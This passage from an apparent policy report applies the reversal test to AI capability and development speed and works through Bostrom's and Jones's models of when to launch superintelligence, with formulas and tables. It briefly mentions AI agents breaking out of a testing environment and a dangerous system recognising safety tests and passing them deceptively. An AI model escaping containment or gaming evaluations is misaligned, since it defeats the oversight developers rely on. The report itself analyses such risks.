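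This works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence, which people preserve by taking the therapy, or whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which they preserve by leaving the water alone. In the story, people can't preserve both, so a general preference for the status quo no longer favours one answer. Bostrom and Ord add that anyone who refuses to poison the water has already taken account of the risks and costs of a cleverer population.

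The philosopher Christian Weidemann objects that the double reversal test can obscure the practical question, which is often whether an enhancement's benefits outweigh the burdens of the transition. As an invented example, suppose that undergoing the therapy lowers well-being by 10 units, avoiding brain damage is worth 15, and being cleverer than we are now is worth 8. People should take the therapy when the poison arrives, because they lose 10 units to avoid losing 15. They should not poison the water again later, because they would lose the 8 units without recovering the 10. But if the poison never arrives, they should not take the therapy, because they would lose 10 units to gain 8.

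Bostrom and Ord avoid this result by assuming that the therapy is affordable as well as safe, which is fair enough for a thought experiment. Their story is good evidence that higher intelligence would be worth having, but it doesn't show whether a real treatment would be worth the expense and risk.

### Are people sets of adjustable quantities?

The philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann, who thinks ethicists waste effort on technologies that may never exist, makes a more basic objection in *If and Then* (2007). He accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already at its best and supporting enhancement. He also thinks they put the burden of proof on the wrong people. Someone who wants action on climate change has to produce evidence that the threat is real, but under the reversal test, people unwilling to prepare for an unknown future have to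 justify themselves.

The charge that the reversal test poses a false choice is overstated. A critic can meet the test's burden of justification by citing transition costs or risks, without believing that the current level is the best one. The burden also falls only on people who have already concluded that both an increase and a decrease would be bad, so Nordmann can avoid it by saying that it is too early to judge.

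That answer was easier to defend in 2007 than it is now, at least for AI. In the same article, Nordmann criticised Bostrom for arguing that we should take seriously the possibility of human-level machine intelligence within 50 years. Frontier models are already on sale, so governments can hardly dismiss the subject as a distraction from the present.

Nordmann is more convincing when he denies that a human being is "a collection of parameters", each of which engineers could improve in isolation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that biomedical enhancements improve particular traits rather than whole persons, so they involve trade-offs. A longer life, for example, may be worth less if it ends in a long period of frailty. A graph of intelligence against social benefit holds everything else constant, but sympathy, patience or ambition might change too.

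Clarke discussed a conservative version of this worry in 2016, the argument that enhancement would disturb a biological and social harmony. If human traits and institutions are adjusted to one another, a change in either direction could upset the balance. That would explain why the present value of a trait is better than a slightly higher or lower one, which would meet the burden set by the reversal test. But the critic would need evidence that the trait in question is part of such a balance. Schools have raised people's abilities for generations, and hardly anyone argues that mass literacy has upset one.

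### Why have we not evolved that way?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) agree that the conservative worry has some merit, because the human body is extremely complex, we understand it poorly, and even doctors who are only trying to repair it often do harm. They therefore propose the evolutionary optimality challenge. If an intervention would really be an enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) update the argument in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* and compare it to G. K. Chesterton's advice that reformers should not remove a fence until they have found out why somebody put it up.

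A proposal can meet the challenge in three ways. One is to show that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, which was a heavy burden when food was scarce. A drug that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories could have harmed our ancestors and still be good for us.

Natural selection favours traits that help organisms pass on their genes, whether or not those traits make anyone happy, so its standard sometimes differs from our values. Bostrom and Sandberg compare us to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn one into a crude device for collecting rain. He can do this without being a better engineer than the car's designers because he wants something different from it.

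Evolution also sometimes lacked the means to produce a useful trait. It cannot plan ahead, so it may never produce a trait that is useful only when fully developed and harmful at every earlier stage, whereas a genetic engineer can start from the goal and work backwards. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this answer, because evolution has often achieved with simple materials what modern laboratories cannot.

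Some proposed enhancements fail, or at least need more research. Modafinil, a drug used by tired pilots, lets people stay awake longer. If sleep only saved energy, we could safely sleep less now that food is plentiful. But sleep has other functions that scientists do not understand well, so we can't yet tell what we would lose. Even when there is a good explanation of why an enhancement would be safe, it may not be desirable. For example, few people would benefit from more productive sweat glands.

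### The level of AI capability

Applying these tests to AI is this report's own analysis. The evolutionary challenge mostly does not apply to AI, because Bostrom and colleagues specify that the system they are concerned with is the human organism, which a new AI model does not change. Humans did not evolve to think like a superintelligence because our ancestors' brains had to fit through the birth canal and run on scarce food. A machine has neither constraint, which suggests that it could be more intelligent than humans, but not that it would be safe to build. The challenge protects arrangements that have worked for a very long time for reasons we may not know, and a frontier model has no such record. It does apply when people use AI to alter human beings, for instance by designing a drug to reduce the need for sleep.

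The reversal test needs only a quantity that can go up or down, such as the capability of the best systems, so it suits AI better. Suppose a woman opposes any system more capable than those we have. If she would also like companies to withdraw their latest models, she passes the test. If she would rather keep them, she has to explain why today's level of capability is better than one slightly higher or lower.

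Wanting to stop AI development at today's level is suspicious because that level keeps changing. In 2023, many people wanted developers to pause at the level of GPT-4. If someone agreed with them then, and now wants to stop at a much higher level without giving up anything built since, her preferred level has risen with the technology, and perhaps she would object to whatever came next.

She has some good replies. She may think that a lower level would have been better, but that hospitals and businesses now depend on the current models, so withdrawing them would disrupt their work. She may also argue from risk, where AI differs greatly from the enhancement Bostrom and Ord had in mind, which they assumed was medically safe. A company that withdraws a model by mistake can release it again the next year, but nobody can reverse human extinction.

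Suppose that the next step up in capability would bring a benefit of 10 units if it goes well, but has a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −1,000. Its expected value is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000, a loss of about 10. Suppose also that a step down would lose 5 units of benefit. Both changes are then worse than staying put, for reasons unrelated to status quo bias. People have lived with systems up to the present level and know something about how dangerous they are, but they have no experience of anything above it. Because experience always ends at the current level, it would be no coincidence if that were also the safest place to stop.

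A modest rise in human intelligence would not take us as far beyond what we already know. Many people are already well above average in intelligence, and we know roughly what they are like, though we have never seen a whole society of them. A superintelligence would have no such precedent. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum.

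This defence could rule out every new technology, though, because no one has experience of the next level before reaching it. People who refused every step on that ground would have no aeroplanes or vaccines. The defence succeeds only when the possible loss is large enough and likely enough. If the chance of catastrophe in the example were 0.5 per cent, the step up would have an expected value of about +5, and our opponent would have failed to meet the burden. She also has to count the risks of doing without better AI. So the appeal to risk answers the charge of bias, but it still requires the weighing of harms and benefits that people with conclusive reasons could avoid.

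The danger may also become hard to reverse well before a disaster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that developers must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, and that limits should be conservative because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. It also warns that AI able to automate much of AI research could find better algorithms that make up for limits on hardware. Such algorithms would be harder to control than computers, which a government can seize, because researchers would still know how they work.

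The reversal test is weakest against a conditional ban. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes an October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Someone can sign such a statement without thinking that today's capability is the best possible. The test has much more force against someone who would forbid every improvement, including a slightly more accurate program for reading X-rays, because that change is small and a hospital can go back to the old program if the new one makes mistakes.

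Applying the double reversal test to AI requires a new scenario. In this one, a hidden flaw gradually slows the chips in every data centre, so AI systems become worse at diagnosing cancer. Engineers restore the lost performance with a more efficient training method, and few people object. Years later, factories correct the flaw. The new chips and the new method together will make AI far more capable than it was before the slowdown. Should governments keep the faulty chips?

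Keeping the faulty chips may not be absurd in the way that poisoning the water to keep people from becoming cleverer is. If the new chips would only make diagnosis more accurate, we should install them. If they would produce systems that could escape human control, a government might well decide to limit the hardware, as some people already propose. The test therefore gives no general argument for raising AI capability, because the answer depends on what the more capable systems would do. It can still help someone examine her own motives. If she would install the new chips but opposes reaching the same level of capability through research, she probably objects to the research rather than the level.

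### The pace of progress

The reversal test also applies to the speed of AI development, which people could raise or lower. Under the test, people who resist a slowdown but would also be alarmed if progress doubled in speed have to explain why the present speed is best. Many opponents of a slowdown would like progress to be even faster, and many supporters would be glad if it had always been slower, so they have nothing to explain because they don't claim that the present speed is best.

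Companies and countries set the speed of AI development by competing with one another, and none of them chose it because it was best for humanity. Defenders of the current speed therefore cannot say that evolution found the right one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the example of Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. An executive who thinks the race is too fast for safety may still keep up, because slowing down alone could mean losing.

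Competition often finds good results that nobody planned, such as the price of bread, but it works best when those who make the decisions bear the losses and receive the benefits. AI companies would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to go too fast. They also receive only part of the benefit of a cure, which may make them go too slowly. These two errors are very unlikely to cancel exactly.

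The history of other technologies also suggests that the speed at which they happen to arrive is not special. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She also lists technologies that people have deliberately slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food. The list supports her main conclusion that restraint is not radical. But some of her cases suggest that caution can be excessive. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while it was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

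Each side of the AI debate nevertheless tries to place the burden of proof on the other. Opponents of a moratorium argue that societies do not pause most new technologies, so anyone who wants to pause this one must show that a pause would clearly do more good than harm. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, argues instead that anyone who helps speed up AI should first have an "overwhelming" case for doing so, because developers already have strong incentives to make AI more capable and any one group can do so without the consent of the rest. Grace suggests that asking for a slowdown may seem to need more justification because it interferes with other people's projects.

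The reversal test favors neither faster nor slower AI development. It also doesn't weaken the liberal presumption against coercion. Under Mill's harm principle, a government that forces companies to slow down must still justify doing so, even if nobody can defend the current pace.

People who want to pace AI development may be defending something close to the present speed. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Someone who agrees with Eth doesn't have to think 65 is ideal, since he could object to 10,000 and still prefer 50 or 80. But if he would refuse to go even slightly faster or slower, he has to explain why 65 is better than the speeds near it.

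He could appeal to irreversibility again. Faster progress leaves less time to find faults in one model before companies train the next, and a mistake with a sufficiently capable model may be permanent. This is a good reason to fear acceleration, but it is also a reason to go slower than we do now. To defend the present speed, he must show that slowing down could cause permanent losses too. Patients who die during a delay are one such loss, and a careful developer's lead over careless rivals may be another, if it cannot be regained. He would then have to calculate whether the losses balance at the present speed or at half of it.

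*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) offers one possible version of such a calculation. It models a developer that wants to pause for safety research but has a limited lead and must keep the danger in every month below a fixed ceiling. The pause has to start before the danger passes the ceiling, last long enough to make the later models safe, and end before the lead runs out. In one scenario with a 12-month pause, starting too early fails because safety research still yields little and what people learn would fade before the final models arrive, while starting too late lets the danger pass the ceiling before the pause begins.

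The result depends on numbers that nobody knows for real systems, such as how quickly safety research progresses, and on a ceiling that somebody has to choose. It is still the right kind of answer to the reversal test, because its reasons for a particular schedule would hold however fast the industry was moving.

A pause would become the new status quo, and the same bias could then favour keeping it. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for a three-month review, and they never reopened. The German government had other reasons for closing them, including strong public opposition to nuclear power, so bias may have had little to do with it. But officials who want to extend a pause on AI should consider whether they would introduce one if development were under way.

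## Weighing risk against longer lives for people now alive

Deciding how long a pause should last requires comparing the people who would die waiting for cures with the people a rushed superintelligence might kill. Bostrom makes this comparison in detail. He likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of death. The operation might kill her at once, but if it succeeds she will have many more years in better health. She could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, though she might die before one arrives. Bostrom thinks this analogy fits better than other writers' comparison of launching a superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player risks death for no good reason.

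In this analogy, humanity's disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". That is true of everyone now alive, but humanity would continue through its descendants. He deliberately leaves those descendants out by taking a person-affecting view, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work.

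### Launch now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person now alive has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 years on average.

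Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1 per cent.

If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 per cent. If each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now, this limit would rise to 66.7 per cent and the earlier one to 98.6 per cent.

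In Bostrom's model, developing AI gives a higher life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe up to 97 per cent, because he assumes that success would make the rest of our lives 35 times longer. When a critic wrongly took this to mean that he considers a 97 per cent risk acceptable, Bostrom replied that the model shows only which choice gives the higher life expectancy under its assumptions, and that it ignores how the benefits are distributed and how people value very long lives. The distinction is sound, but his abstract makes the misreading easy, because he writes there that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

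### How long to wait

People can also launch later, after safety research has made success more likely. Let *m*₀ be yearly mortality before the launch and *m*₁ yearly mortality after a successful one, so that *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. Let *p* be the probability that a launch would kill everyone, and let it fall at a continuous rate *k*. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, from 50 per cent to 45 and then to 40.5, *k* is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The expected years of life from a launch at time *t* are

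*E*(*t*) = (1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by life expectancy afterwards.

To find the best moment, we can ask what a little more delay would gain and lose. It makes the launch safer, which adds life expectancy at a rate of *kp*/*m*₁ years for each year of delay, and people also live through the delay itself, which adds one year per year. But people die while they wait, at the rate *m*₀, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of 1/*m*₁ more years. The gains and losses balance when

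*kp*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁, which gives *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

Delaying the launch increases life expectancy until the risk falls to the level at which the gains and losses from further delay are equal. With Bostrom's mortality figures and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, that level is about 18.6 per cent. At that point, each year of delay adds about 27.5 years of life expectancy by making the launch safer, plus the one year lived while waiting, and removes about 28.5 years through deaths during the delay.

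A risk that starts at 20 per cent falls to 18.6 per cent in 8.1 months, while one that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Some experts think the risk is as high as 50 per cent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about that chance that smarter-than-human AI kills us all.

The delay matters far more when the risk is high. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. If it starts at 20 per cent, waiting 8.1 months raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to less than 1,121. In that case, launching immediately or waiting somewhat longer would give almost the same life expectancy.

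The wait also depends on how quickly research makes the launch safer. Starting from a 50 per cent risk, people should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, because they would die faster than safety improved. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 per cent a year, but only 3.9 years at 50 per cent and 1.7 years at 90 per cent, because the work is soon done. If research makes no progress at all, *k* is zero and the formula gives the 97.1 per cent limit of the now-or-never choice. (One entry in Bostrom's table does not match his formula. For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the correct figure is 31.4.)

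A launch with an 18.6 per cent risk would still be extremely dangerous. With 8 billion people alive, it would mean about 1.5 billion expected deaths, more than nine times as many as at Aaronson's 2 per cent.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, on top of the chance of dying before the future arrives. At this rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years about as much as 18, so success makes life less than twice as valuable instead of 35 times. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile falls from 97.1 per cent to about 44 per cent. If people can wait for a safer launch, the best wait lengthens to 2.6 years when the initial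 risk is 20 per cent and to 11.3 years when it is 50 per cent.

If life after the launch is also twice as good, people have more reason to launch sooner. They should launch immediately if the risk is 20 per cent, and wait 6.7 years if it starts at 50 per cent. Further improvements in quality of life have less and less effect on when to launch. However good the future, at this discount rate and this rate of safety progress, nobody should launch immediately if the risk is above about 34 per cent, because waiting improves their chance of reaching that future.

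So far, the model has treated a life twice as long as twice as valuable. But few people would risk immediate death on a coin toss for a chance to double their remaining years. Bostrom therefore raises the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life to the power 0.74, based on studies of how people value survival. Doubling that length then makes the life only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would need about a 60 per cent chance of winning to take the bet. With this change, the model's wait is 1.1 years for a starting risk of 20 per cent and 8.4 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent.

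The table shows how the two cases change as Bostrom adds these assumptions. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, and in every row the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumption added | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
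| Life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 20% and 24.7% |
| Diminishing returns to life-years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 17.9% and 20.6% |

In every row of the table, someone who starts from a 50 per cent risk should wait for years, so the model does not support launching such a system today. But none of the changes brings the risk at launch below 15 per cent. Faster safety research would lower it much further. If the risk fell by 50 per cent a year, people who shared all the assumptions in the table would launch when it reached about 4 per cent.

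### Fast development, then a short pause

The calculations above assume that people could launch a system at any time and that safety improves steadily. Nobody has yet built such a system, and researchers may learn much more once they have one to examine. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, when researchers could study the system under controlled conditions, look for faults and use its own abilities in their work. Progress would slow after they solved the easiest problems.

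In his main scenarios, once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about three and a half months, then 25 per cent for the following year. It then falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and by 2 per cent a year after that. A risk that starts at 50 per cent would fall to about 35 per cent after the first phase and 26 per cent a year later. If it would fall by only 5 per cent a year over the next five years, the best choice is to launch at that point, after a pause of 1.3 years.

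This gives people a reason to reach the pause sooner. Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is now 50 per cent, and research on weaker systems lowers it by 5 per cent a year. If people develop the system at the normal pace and then pause for 1.3 years, they launch after 6.3 years at a risk of about 20 per cent. If they could build it immediately and pause for the same time, they would launch five years earlier at a risk of 26 per cent. About 12 per cent of people now alive would die in those five years, so under Bostrom's assumptions the quicker route is better. If the initial risk is 95 per cent, the slower route is better, and people should take the full five years and then pause for another five.

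Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It makes sense only if the system is safe to keep in a laboratory before launch, which his model assumes by placing all the danger from the new system at its launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, separates the danger of operating the model a company already has from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause in development stops only the second. Danger before launch is a practical concern, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment. If a system might escape while researchers study it, rushing to build it could bring the catastrophe forward, and people may be safer learning what they can from weaker models.

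Bostrom considers that the world could become more dangerous around this time, for instance because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons. In one of his scenarios, if yearly mortality doubled, the best pause starting from a 20 per cent risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. This is a good reason for a shorter pause if a launch would remove the danger, but a poor one if the danger comes from the system awaiting launch.

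Safety tests let people decide how long to pause as they learn more, instead of fixing the length in advance. In Bostrom's example, the system's risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

A simpler invented example shows how much one test result can change a risk estimate. If a system is equally likely to have a 5 per cent or an 80 per cent risk, its average risk is 42.5 per cent. If it passes a test, the chance that it is the safer kind rises to 83 per cent, and the average risk falls to 18 per cent. If it fails, the average risk rises to about 76 per cent. People should therefore launch sooner after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

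Tests do not always make the launch safer. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. In another, they lengthen the pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lower the risk from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Both results are improvements by his standard, because people spend less time waiting when the evidence is good. But the model assumes that the tests, though imprecise, cannot be deceived. A dangerous system that recognised a test could pass it every time, and its developers would then launch early on false evidence. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

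Bostrom also warns that nobody can simply choose the best date. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later. A pause that exempts the armed forces could move the work into secret military programmes. If hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance abruptly when it ends. A short pause might also become permanent. He therefore finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up.

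### The old, the sick and the poor

Remaining life expectancy may average 40 years, but it varies widely between people. An old woman might expect to live 8 more years and a young one 60. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and both would live 1,400 years after a successful launch, then under the basic formula the old woman benefits from waiting only until the risk falls to about 54 per cent, and the young one until it falls to about 13 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent now, the best time to launch is today for the old woman and in almost 13 years for the young one.

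Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this view favors a shorter wait before launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for better odds. Bostrom points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

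The argument depends on how we decide who is badly off. If the badly off are people with few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If they are people who have lived few years so far, the young get extra weight and the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example. Two people, aged 10 and 20, will both die at 30 unless they receive a drug that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. He does not think the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just because she has lived fewer years.

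The best wait would be significantly longer if dying before about 70 were bad but living much past that age brought little extra benefit. Old people would then gain little from the launch, while young people could lose the decades that matter most. Bostrom suspects that this view is attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people value more time. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

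Commenters on the paper raise the more serious difficulty that the people who most need the treatment might not get it. If only a tenth of humanity received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years. By that average, launching now would still be better than never launching if the risk were below about 77 per cent. But the other nine-tenths would face the risk and gain no extra years, and the poor would probably be among them. Bostrom acknowledges that the benefits could go disproportionately to the leading country or company, but he leaves that question out of the paper, although the argument from priority for the worst-off needs an answer to it.

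### What people actually want

Even people who would receive the treatment might not want the gamble. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks most people would find it crazy to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, so this is a guess, but he is surely right that people care about more than the length and pleasantness of their own lives. Many want their children to have a future, or do not want the world to end. He separately objects that the paper never mentions consent.

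Bostrom expects people's concern for their families to have little overall effect, because a grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, while a young man may want an earlier one for the sake of his parents. This answers the point about relatives who are alive today, but not the wish that humanity should survive, which he concedes belongs in a different analysis.

Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis supports no particular policy. He also told a commenter that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible position and so is worth studying on its own. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but a government can't take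 a launch date from the paper without first deciding how much weight to give everything he left out.

### How much longer would people live?

The model's most conspicuous number, 1,400 years, is also the easiest to attack. One commenter complained that Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked the figure "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point.

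Assuming a larger gain in life expectancy makes little difference to how long people should wait. If people never died after a successful launch, *m*₁ would be zero and the risk at which they should stop waiting would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. But if superintelligence added only 20 years of life, they should wait until the risk had fallen to 6.4 per cent. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, that would take almost 11 years instead of 8.1 months. From 50 per cent, it would take between 19 and 20 years. The case for a quick launch therefore depends on a cure for ageing, or something close to it, and cures for cancer and heart disease alone would not be enough.

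Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. If it doubled the average person's remaining years from 40 to 80, people would lose less by waiting, and they should wait until the risk had fallen to 10 per cent. That would take 6.6 years if the risk started at 20 per cent and 15.3 years if it started at 50 per cent. Bostrom accepts this reasoning. He thinks that if we became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when the risk could be minimal.

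Bostrom does not estimate how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is, and a commenter objected that this was a strange omission from a paper that models safety research so carefully. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and takes this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. The same hope could support a long pause just before superintelligence, while weaker systems work on ageing. He also says that cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, would reduce what people lose by waiting if it worked, but that hardly anyone signs up for it.

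### How fast does safety improve?

As Gan notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk. A wrong estimate of this rate, *k*, could be disastrous. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and people believe it is falling by 10 per cent a year, when it is really falling by 1 per cent. They would wait 9.4 years and launch believing the risk was 18.6 per cent, but it would actually be about 45 per cent.

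The risk could also fall much faster than 10 per cent a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause at the right time would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If the risk kept falling at that rate, people who followed Bostrom's basic formula would wait about 4.8 years and launch with a 3.7 per cent risk, compared with about 13 years and an 18.6 per cent risk at the slower rate. The faster rate is an assumption too, and the first year of a pause may well reduce the risk the most.

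Bostrom tabulates rates of progress from zero to 99 per cent a year, but advises readers not to fixate on particular numbers. He thinks the general pattern is more reliable: long waits make sense only if the risk is very high and research reduces it neither very quickly nor very slowly. This follows from his assumptions, but a government using it would still have to know roughly how fast the risk was falling. A mistake about that could change the best policy from waiting many years to launching immediately.

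### People who do not exist yet

The surgery analogy fails in one important respect. When a patient dies in surgery, the rest of humanity lives on, but if launching a superintelligence kills everyone, nobody is left to have children.

A commenter proposed a thought experiment in which someone could give 3 per cent of people, chosen at random, 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. This would raise life expectancy slightly, from the 40 years we can expect now to 42. Launching an AI with a 97 per cent risk of extinction offers each person the same odds, but it is worse in one way, because the survivors in the thought experiment could rebuild humanity. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to advance, and that the thought experiment would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. Both points are fair,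 but they also imply that a gain in life expectancy does not by itself determine whether a gamble is permissible.

Even limited concern for future people can change how long people would choose to wait before launch. In another calculation from the comments on Bostrom's paper, people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 18.6 per cent. The wait grows so much because, in this case, several more years of delay take away only a small share of what people now alive stand to gain.

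Bostrom doubts that governments care much about the distant future, because they spend far less on storing nuclear waste and preventing climate change than on benefits for their present citizens, and they leave large debts to later generations. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. The critic's argument is more convincing, since justifying the 11-year wait requires only that people be willing to give up a tenth of a very long life to keep humanity going.

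## Weighing growth, future generations and unreliable probabilities

Bostrom's model counts the benefits of superintelligence mainly as extra years of life for people now alive. Economists usually start with income and ask how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for becoming much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones answers by imagining a planner who decides, for everyone's benefit, how long to use an AI that is both very productive and dangerous.

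### Growth against extinction

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using the AI raises consumption (what people spend on goods and services) by 10 per cent but carries a small chance of killing everyone. The 10 per cent figure is optimistic, since American growth has averaged about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. To compare money with lives, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, as Americans typically do. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

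Let *g* be the growth that the AI brings each year, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* < *g*.

If the risk δ is 1 per cent, the cost is 6 per cent of consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so the planner uses the AI. If δ is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent and she should never switch it on. Jones says that he made up both values, and that what we know about AI is compatible with either.

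If she does switch it on, she has to decide when to stop. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. With a 1 per cent risk, she should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and *v* rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before she stops. That takes 40 years, and the total chance of extinction over that period is 33 per cent.

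Many economists think extra consumption loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. They describe the speed with a number, γ, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. When γ is 2, a person's yearly well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. The average American now has a well-being of 6, and nobody can exceed 7, however rich. The planner then uses the AI for only four and a half years, raises consumption by 57 per cent and accepts a 4 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, she stops after 2.4 years and accepts about a 2 per cent chance.

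Jones points out that poor people would be more willing to take such gambles than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. His model's planner uses the American average, so the planner's decision may be too cautious for a farmer in a poor country and too reckless for a well-off professional.

In a second model, all the danger comes at the moment people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The table shows the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still adopt the AI. Jones also considers an AI that makes everyone infinitely rich overnight, and one that halves mortality, which raises life expectancy to 200.

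| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

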